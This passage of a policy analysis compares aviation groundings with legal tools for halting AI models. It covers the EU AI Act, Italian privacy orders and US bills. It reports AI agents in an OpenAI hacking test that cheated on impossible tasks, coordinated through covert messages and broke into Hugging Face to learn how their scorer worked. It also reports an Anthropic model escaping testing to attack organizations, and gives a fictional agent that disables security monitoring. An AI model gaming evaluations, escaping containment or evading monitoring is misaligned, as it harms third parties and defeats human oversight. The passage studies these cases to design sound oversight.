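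Neither law gives an official the power to order a halt. They could still help a regulator that has that power by alerting it to incidents. Unlike smoke in a 787, a model's misbehavior on its developer's own servers may leave no sign that outsiders can see.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November article in Reason, a magazine critical of the bill.

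The ban resembles a product rule because it would apply to any system with the listed traits, whoever built it. But unlike a directive, which responds to a fault in an existing design, it would prohibit a category in advance, including systems that nobody has built. The hard part in practice would be deciding whether a particular model had one of the traits. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new Congress takes office in January 2027.

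### The Pentagon's measure against a supplier

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label the government uses to keep a supplier's products out of sensitive purchases. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

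The designation restricted who could do business with the government, and other customers could go on using Claude. It was neither a product rule nor an emergency order in the FAA's sense. The closest parallel in aviation would be an air force that stopped buying from Boeing while airlines kept flying its airplanes.

Anthropic challenged two parallel designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

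The California ruling also matters for a real halt, because a government that stops a model soon after a public quarrel with its maker can expect the company to claim retaliation. The government's best answer would be published technical findings, but Commerce published none in June.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This is a problem for anyone who wants to be able to halt a model, because the same kind of control let Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it received the letter. If a customer insists that a model's maker have no control over it, the maker will be unable to halt it.

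### Italy's two data protection orders

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets an authority limit or ban such processing temporarily or permanently. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgent procedure, for the other members to confirm later.

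The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, that it seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and that it did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a leak had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. None of these findings concerned the model's capabilities.

The order restricted data processing, but a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The order did not name the underlying models or bind other companies that used them in their own products.

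On April 11 the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to get the ban suspended. The requirements included publishing a fuller privacy notice, giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and asking users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, four weeks after it went offline.

The Garante used something very close to an emergency order. It acted immediately against one company and lifted the ban by a further decision. Within two weeks of imposing the ban, it also set out the conditions for ending it, which the FAA did not do with the 737 MAX order. This was easier for the Garante because a lawyer can draft a privacy notice in days, while Boeing had to redesign flight control software.

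The order against DeepSeek in January 2025 was faster and achieved less. On January 28 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called their reply completely insufficient and on January 30 ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

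By then the DeepSeek app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, so the order didn't cause its removal. The order also had no effect on the model itself, because DeepSeek had released the files of R1 for anyone to download, and a person who ran them on a computer in Milan sent no data to the companies the Garante had named. In the ChatGPT case, by contrast, the company that received the order controlled every copy of the model behind the service.

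### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a part on *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of tasks and which companies build into many different products. The European Commission enforces this part itself, through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures that the Commission "may request" from a model's provider, "where necessary and appropriate":

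- steps to meet the provider's basic duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation;
- measures to reduce a risk, if a formal evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are finished products, but the terms presumably mean much the same for models. Withdrawal stops further distribution, while recall means getting the product back from those who already have it, or disabling it.

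Recall is the strongest measure but has the weakest stated condition. The Commission can ask for risk reduction under the second item only after an evaluation, whereas the third item requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the third item would let the Commission recall a model it had never tested.

A court would probably expect more than that. The Act's preamble, which Springlex reproduces, describes recall as a way to enforce providers' obligations, which suggests that the Commission should first find that a provider has breached one. The preamble also gives providers the procedural rights in an EU regulation on product checks. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, but in an urgent case the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards.

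Article 93 concerns a particular model, as an airworthiness directive concerns a particular product, but like an emergency order it binds a specific party, here only the model's provider. Goglia wanted the FAA to direct its 787 action at Boeing rather than at the airlines, and Article 93 takes roughly that approach. A business that runs its own copy of a recalled model would not be violating the Commission's request, whereas an airline that ignores a directive violates it.

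Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Such commitments are somewhat like an alternative method of compliance, except that the provider can offer them before any ban. Article 93 does not specify how long a restriction lasts or what a provider must do to bring back a withdrawn model.

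### How binding is a "request"?

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. If every US-registered 737 MAX flew five times a day despite a grounding, the fines would take about a year to reach that amount.

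But the Commission cannot impose the fine quickly. It has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that expected to earn more than the fine by keeping a model on sale would have a financial reason to refuse, though it would be defying the authority that regulates its other models.

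The European Commission gave itself a faster way to intervene shortly before its enforcement powers began. Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order *interim measures*, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, and the Commission must find *prima facie*, meaning on first appearances, that the provider has infringed the Act.

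This is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency order for AI. The main difference is that the FAA Administrator needs only an emergency, while the Commission must also point to an apparent violation. This difference may matter little in practice, because the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can argue that its provider probably failed to do so.

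Article 5(3) has a less secure legal basis. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures. In competition law and the Digital Services Act, EU legislators put the power to order such measures in the main law. A provider could argue that the Commission created a new power when it had authority only to write procedures for existing ones.

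The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 93 already allows it to have a model taken off the market and that the new implementing regulation only sets out when it can do so urgently. But it would still be unclear whether a provider that disobeyed an urgent order could be fined. Article 101 provides for fines when a provider ignores a measure requested under Article 93, but doesn't mention orders under the implementing regulation. The Commission would be safer if it issued an Article 93 request and an order under the implementing regulation together.

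### What the Commission has done so far

The duties of general-purpose model providers began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. By early December it had used only its power to demand information, the mildest of its new powers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. On September 11, a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission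 had not previously raised a possible recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. According to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

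*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The slow start was partly deliberate. In explaining the new powers, the European Commission called technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and said it might use the formal powers if discussions were not enough. The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cited a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. By comparison, the FAA had more than 40 people working full time on returning a single airplane type to service.

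The summer's incidents also showed a possible limit on the Commission's powers. The AI Act exempts research activities, and both breakouts happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Stanciuc reported the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Even if the Act applies, a recall might not help, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's place on the market. A developer can keep running a withdrawn model on its own computers. The Commission would instead have to rely on its power to request risk reduction, which requires an evaluation first. By contrast, the 737 MAX order also covered Boeing's test flights.

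## Which design suits halting an AI model

An emergency order to the few companies that run a model is probably the best way to halt it in the first hours. A product rule becomes more useful once many people hold copies and an agency can identify the faulty version. This is an inference from the aviation cases, since no government has yet had both instruments for AI.

### Halting a hosted model

In this fictional example, a developer called Norwick runs a model called N4 on its own computers for the public. Two cloud companies also run N4 for their customers. Forty businesses have made modified copies by training N4 further on their own documents. Thirty of those copies run at the two cloud companies, and ten on the businesses' own machines. One morning, two users report that N4, working as an agent, has switched off their security monitoring, and nobody knows why.

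A product rule modeled on the 787 directive might read:

> No one may run N4, or any model made by training N4 further, until they have corrected it by a method that the agency's head of engineering approves. Anyone may still run N4 to study the fault, if N4 is cut off from other systems.

An order modeled on the one for the 737 MAX might read:

> Norwick and the two cloud companies must stop running N4, and every model made by training N4 further, for themselves and for their customers. An agent in the middle of a task has ten minutes to reach a safe stopping point. Within 24 hours, Norwick must give the agency a list of everyone who holds a copy.

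| | Product rule | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stop in the first hour | Norwick, the cloud companies and any business the agency has reached | Norwick and the cloud companies |
| Who keeps running N4 | Businesses with their own machines, until they receive the rule or the agency publishes it | Businesses with their own machines, until the agency orders them to stop too |
| What permits a restart | An approved fix, which each holder can apply separately | A decision by the agency to lift or change the order |
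| Who can challenge it | Anyone who holds a copy | The three companies, and perhaps their customers |

In the first hour, the two drafts would stop almost the same copies. The rule would bind people when they received it, as an emergency directive does, and at first the agency would probably know how to reach only Norwick and the cloud companies. The FAA can look up aircraft owners in a registry, but copies of AI models have no registry. Under either draft, the cloud companies would have to shut down the 30 modified copies on their computers.

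The rule works better the next day, when Norwick hands over its list. (If the agency had issued only the rule, it would need some other power to demand the list.) The agency can send the same text to the ten remaining businesses, and publication will bind anyone missing from the list. If it had used an order, it would have to issue a second one naming those businesses. It could instead have addressed the first order to "anyone who runs N4 in the United States", much as the FAA did with the MAX, but then it would have the same difficulty finding everyone.

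Both drafts assume that the modified copies have N4's fault. The FAA makes a similar assumption when it applies a directive to altered aircraft. The assumption is less reliable for a model, because further training might have removed the fault or made it worse. Under the rule, a business could show that its copy was safe and ask the agency to approve that as an alternative method of compliance. The order has no such procedure unless its drafters add one.

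If Congress copied the FAA's review provision, anyone with a "substantial interest" could challenge either instrument in court. That would probably include a business whose customer service had stopped working because of an order to its cloud company.

### Halting an open-weight model

Suppose instead that Norwick had published N4's *weights*, the file of numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, and that 50,000 people had downloaded it. An order could require Norwick and the main download sites to remove the file, and cloud companies to stop running the model, but it would not affect the copies people already had.

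A rule would forbid everyone in the country from running N4, including people the agency had never heard of. Banks and hospitals would mostly obey once they knew about it, but criminals wouldn't, and people abroad would have no duty to. An airline can't fly a grounded airplane without someone noticing, but a person could run a model on a computer in a spare room unnoticed.

Neither instrument reaches every copy of N4, and the better choice depends on the danger. If N4 damages its users' systems, most users will want to stop running it and can learn from a published rule that they should. If N4 is dangerous because it helps people build weapons, the people trying to build them will ignore the rule, and publishing the reason for the ban could alert more people to what the model can do. Even then, an order to cloud companies could help a little, because the largest models need expensive hardware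 that many people have to rent.

Restarting would also be awkward, because Norwick could publish a corrected version but couldn't install it for anyone. A rule could at least specify which version holders may use, whereas under an order to Norwick they would have to find that out for themselves.

### Arguments for an order

Few companies run the most advanced models, and an agency can reach them in minutes with either an order or a product rule. If the law followed the aviation pattern, the agency would need only an emergency to issue an order, but before issuing a product rule it would have to define the product, find it unsafe and show good cause for skipping public comment.

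An order is also better when the cause of a failure is unknown. The FAA grounded the 787 and the MD-11 by directive before anyone knew why they had failed, but it had physical evidence in the burned batteries and the missing engine. When an AI agent misbehaves, the fault might be in the weights, the developer's instructions to the model, the tools the agent can use or the filters that check its output. If one of Norwick's filters has failed, the ten businesses running N4 on their own machines may not have the problem, and a rule against N4 could shut down ten systems that work properly. An order to Norwick would stop the dangerous service whichever part was at fault.

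An order can also cover conduct inside a laboratory. The FAA's open-door order applied to a way of flying, regardless of the aircraft. Similarly, an agency could order a developer to stop a certain kind of test without knowing which models the developer was testing.

If N4's fault came from a common training method, a competitor's model might share it, and neither an order to one company nor a rule against N4 would cover that model. An agency could order the competitor to stop too, but it would need evidence about the competitor's model.

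### Arguments for a product rule

A product rule is better when many people hold copies of a model, because the agency writes it once and every holder has the same duty. With separate orders, the agency could make other companies switch the model off but let a favored one keep running it.

A rule works only if people can tell whether they have the faulty version. Exact copies are easy to recognize, because a short calculation on the weights file gives a *hash*, a string of characters that identifies the file. But any further training changes the hash, so a list of hashes would miss all 40 modified copies in the example. A hosted model can't be reliably identified by its name, because the developer can change the model overnight and keep the name. A rule would therefore have to cover N4 and any models derived from it, and developers would have to keep records of which model came from which.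 Even then, the rule would probably miss a *distilled* model, one that another company had trained on N4's answers without using its weights.

A rule works best when there is an earlier version to go back to, as with the A320 software that airlines replaced over a weekend. The draft rule forbids N4 and leaves N3 lawful, so a business could switch to N3 the same afternoon without asking anyone. N3 might have its own weaknesses, perhaps ones N4 was supposed to fix, so the agency would need test results for N3 before recommending that businesses go back to it.

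These arguments mostly apply to different stages of the same emergency. On the first day, the agency knows little more than who runs the service. A week later, it may also know which versions of the model are at fault and who has them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident is a hard case for any rule about products on the market because it happened during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

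OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal system. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

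METR's investigation was limited to the period OpenAI set, June 26 to July 13, and to data OpenAI supplied. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts, nearly all from July 7 or later. It relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, though it said the agents were often unreliable. METR accepted no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models.

A rule tied to released products would have missed most of this activity. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, attributed roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. A ban on Sol would also have cut off the public from a version with more safeguards than the one tested, because OpenAI ran the test without the filters it uses to stop dangerous hacking by customers.

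A legislature could make a product rule apply before release by defining the product as any set of weights above a certain size. But the agency would still have to know that the prototype existed, and outsiders didn't. An order to OpenAI to stop all hacking tests until it showed it could contain them would have covered both models without naming either.

OpenAI did much of what such an order would have required, but only after the attack on Hugging Face was over. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began stopping the tests on July 19, locked away the prototype's weights and delayed some training of its most advanced models.

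OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board. On June 27, responders traced a security tool's alert to the agents' messages, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal system, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed some of the flaws and resumed testing. The people leading that response did not understand why the message board mattered.

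A government with a perfect emergency power would probably have been too late as well. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and an agency wouldn't have known whom to order until OpenAI made the connection on July 20. A duty to report such alerts promptly might have helped more than either design, if OpenAI's staff had recognized that they had to report this one.

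### Published proposals and the same test

Several people have proposed powers over AI that draw on aviation. The most prominent is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that would be subject to any such law. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for AI regulation modeled on agencies like the FAA, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse a model's release. The power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. His proposal resembles the FAA's approval of new designs more than its emergency groundings, and he doesn't discuss whether a halt should be an order or a rule.

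The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, under which the outside evaluator cannot block a release. An earlier paper, *Certified Safe* (2024), drew on drug regulation instead of aviation and argued that recall orders could be especially useful for advanced AI, because developers may tolerate more risk than regulators and may gain from keeping an unsafe model in use.

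In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) says that a developer might have to restrict access to a deployed model in extreme cases. To prevent abuse, the company suggests that the law could require the agency to sue for this remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a provisional restriction, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

That time limit would improve on the FAA's emergency order, but another of the framework's options would rule out quick action. It would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an outside evaluation that had found a significant danger, and not on its own assessment of risk. When N4 starts switching off security systems, no one has evaluated the new fault yet. The FAA could not have grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, under that rule, because it acted on its own reading of that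 day's evidence. The framework's remedies also concern deployment, so they would not have stopped OpenAI's internal test.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, is the proposal closest to an emergency order. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored it, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, co-sponsored it, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its emergency power works much like the FAA's, though the bill does not cite aviation. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and tell users what was happening. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day, but only after a hearing.

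The bill also deals with a problem that aviation doesn't have. Any operator can leave an airplane parked, but a company might not be able to switch off a model that has spread through its systems. The bill would therefore require companies to maintain, before any emergency, the technical ability to shut their models down.

In the Norwick example, the bill would probably cover Norwick and perhaps the cloud companies, but few of the 40 businesses. It applies only to companies that make a model available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, counting affiliates. A developer that only published weights might also fall outside the bill, since the definition refers to access through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A download isn't obviously similar, though the Secretary could update the definition by rule.

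The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. An order requires a "covered incident", such as a loss of control or a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, that occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (*Red-teaming* means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the break-in happened on Hugging Face's computers, which were not part of any test. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this argument because it says red-teaming takes place "in a controlled environment", but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

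The exclusion makes sense for ordinary tests, because developers should be able to provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without risking a shutdown. The drafters probably didn't have this incident in mind, since the text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. They could fix the problem by excluding only tests that stay within a controlled environment.

The bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, which would have been slightly too long in this case. If OpenAI had treated the June 27 alert as a covered incident, its report would have been due on July 12, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began.

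Another bill, *The FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk to include a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which covers a prototype in a laboratory. The bill also contains an emergency authority, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If that authority follows the definition, it would not depend on whether a model was on the market.

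### Order first, rule later

An agency can use both designs in turn, as the FAA did when it replaced its MAX order with a directive. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper that applies the law of groundings to AI agents, describes the MAX order as the first step in a repair sequence that ended only when a directive specified what each airplane needed.

On the first morning, the agency would order Norwick and the cloud companies to stop running N4. Over the next few days, it would use Norwick's list to find the ten businesses running N4 on their own machines and, if the danger justified it, order them to stop too. Once engineers knew that the fault was in the weights, the agency would issue a rule that named N4 and its derivatives, described an acceptable fix and let each holder restart after applying it. It would lift the orders only when the rule took effect, so that nobody could lawfully run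 an uncorrected copy in between.

The second step isn't always necessary. OpenAI appears to have held every copy of its prototype, so a rule about the prototype would have added nothing to an order. A rule about how companies run dangerous tests might still have been worthwhile, because other developers run such tests too.

The main risk in this sequence is that the agency never takes the second step. Companies can tolerate a temporary order for years if it lets them keep operating, as helicopter tour companies did after 2018. A company whose main product is off the market can't, and an agency with no deadline can keep it waiting while competitors take its customers. The 737 MAX was still valuable after being grounded for 616 days, but an AI model would probably be obsolete by then.

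An automatic end date could put the model back in use before anyone has fixed it. US railroad and pipeline laws address this risk by letting the agency keep an order in force past its end date if it reaffirms the emergency in writing.

### Safeguards from railroads and pipelines

Under *49 USC 20104*, the Secretary of Transportation can immediately restrict or prohibit railroad operations when an unsafe condition or practice creates an emergency involving a risk of death or injury. The order must describe the condition or practice and set "standards and procedures for obtaining relief". A railroad can then ask for a formal hearing. If that review isn't finished 30 days after the order, the order lapses unless the Secretary decides in writing that the emergency still exists.

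Congress gave the government a similar power over pipelines in 2016. The final rules, published in the Federal Register (2019), require an *imminent hazard*, meaning a substantial likelihood that serious harm may occur before a formal proceeding could be completed. This is a better test for AI than the undefined "emergency" in section 46105(c), because it depends on whether there is time for the ordinary process. The agency may restrict operators only as far as necessary to remove the hazard, and it must first consider the effects on the economy, national security and service to customers. If an operator asks for a review, the agency must prove its case. After 365 days it must reassess the hazard and either lift the order or begin a public rulemaking.

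A pipeline order can also serve some of the purposes of a product rule. The agency gives the example of a serious flaw in a manufacturer's pipe, which could affect many operators. The agency can serve an order on all of them because operators must file annual reports, which keep its contact list current. An AI agency would have a similar list if companies that ran copies of the largest models had to register every year. Such a list would have made it much easier to find the ten businesses in the Norwick example.

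| | Railroad order | Pipeline order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | The order must describe the unsafe condition or practice | The same | The Secretary must report the grounds to Congress; the bill does not require them in the order |
| Route to relief | The order must set standards and procedures | The operator can petition to change or end the order | The company can petition within 48 hours |
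| If the agency does not decide in time | The order lapses 30 days after it was issued, unless the Secretary reaffirms the emergency | The order lapses 30 days after the petition, unless the agency reaffirms the hazard | The petition fails after five days and the order continues |
| Later check | None | After 365 days, the agency lifts the order or begins a rulemaking | None |

The AI Kill Switch Act treats delay in the opposite way from the two transport laws, because a company would lose its petition if the Secretary didn't answer it within five days. The company could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but only the company that received the order would have that right, so a hospital that depended on the model apparently couldn't sue under the bill. The order would have no end date, but the Secretary could issue it only after an incident had occurred, and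 the response would have to be proportionate to the incident.

Courts have enforced limits of this kind against the Federal Railroad Administration. In February 1979, after a series of derailments on the Louisville and Nashville Railroad, some of them fatal, the agency issued an emergency order limiting trains carrying hazardous materials to 30 miles per hour on all 10,600 miles of the railroad's track. A district court struck the order down in June, and in *Louisville and Nashville Railroad Company v. Sullivan* (1980), the D.C. Circuit refused to reinstate it while the agency appealed.

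At that time the statute covered only an unsafe "facility or piece of equipment", and the agency had not shown that the whole network was unsafe. Seven of the 18 accidents it cited had nothing to do with defective track. The order also did not specify what the railroad had to do to get the restrictions lifted. The agency's lawyer admitted that the agency might keep the restrictions on a section of track even after the railroad had repaired it, because the agency was dissatisfied with training and discipline. The judges objected that the agency could not "hold the operation of all trains hostage to compel compliance with other demands".

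A government could do the same with AI, halting a model over a real fault and then keeping it off the market until the developer gave way on something else, such as military use. Anthropic could cite its own dispute with the Pentagon as a reason for concern. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the export controls on Anthropic's models came one day after Amodei published his essay. The timing alone doesn't show that the two were connected.

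A product rule offers some protection here because the agency has to identify a fault in the product, but the protection is incomplete because a rule against N4 would hurt Norwick almost as much as an order would. An emergency order could offer nearly as much protection if the law required the agency to publish the facts it relied on and the conditions for a restart, and to apply the same standard to any competitor whose model had the same fault. The law could also require the agency's engineers to sign the factual findings, as FAA engineering managers sign directives, while leaving the decision to the agency's head. Some facts, such as the details of a jailbreak, would have to stay secret for a while, but a court could read them in private.

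Political pressure can also stop an agency from acting when it should. The railroad law has an unusual remedy, which lets workers sue to compel an emergency order if the Secretary's unreasonable failure to issue one may expose them to imminent physical injury. An AI law could give a similar right to a developer's employees, who may be the only people outside management to know that a test has gone wrong. But few employees would want to sue over their own employer's work, and a court might not decide in time, since it would need days at least and the attack on Hugging Face lasted only a few.
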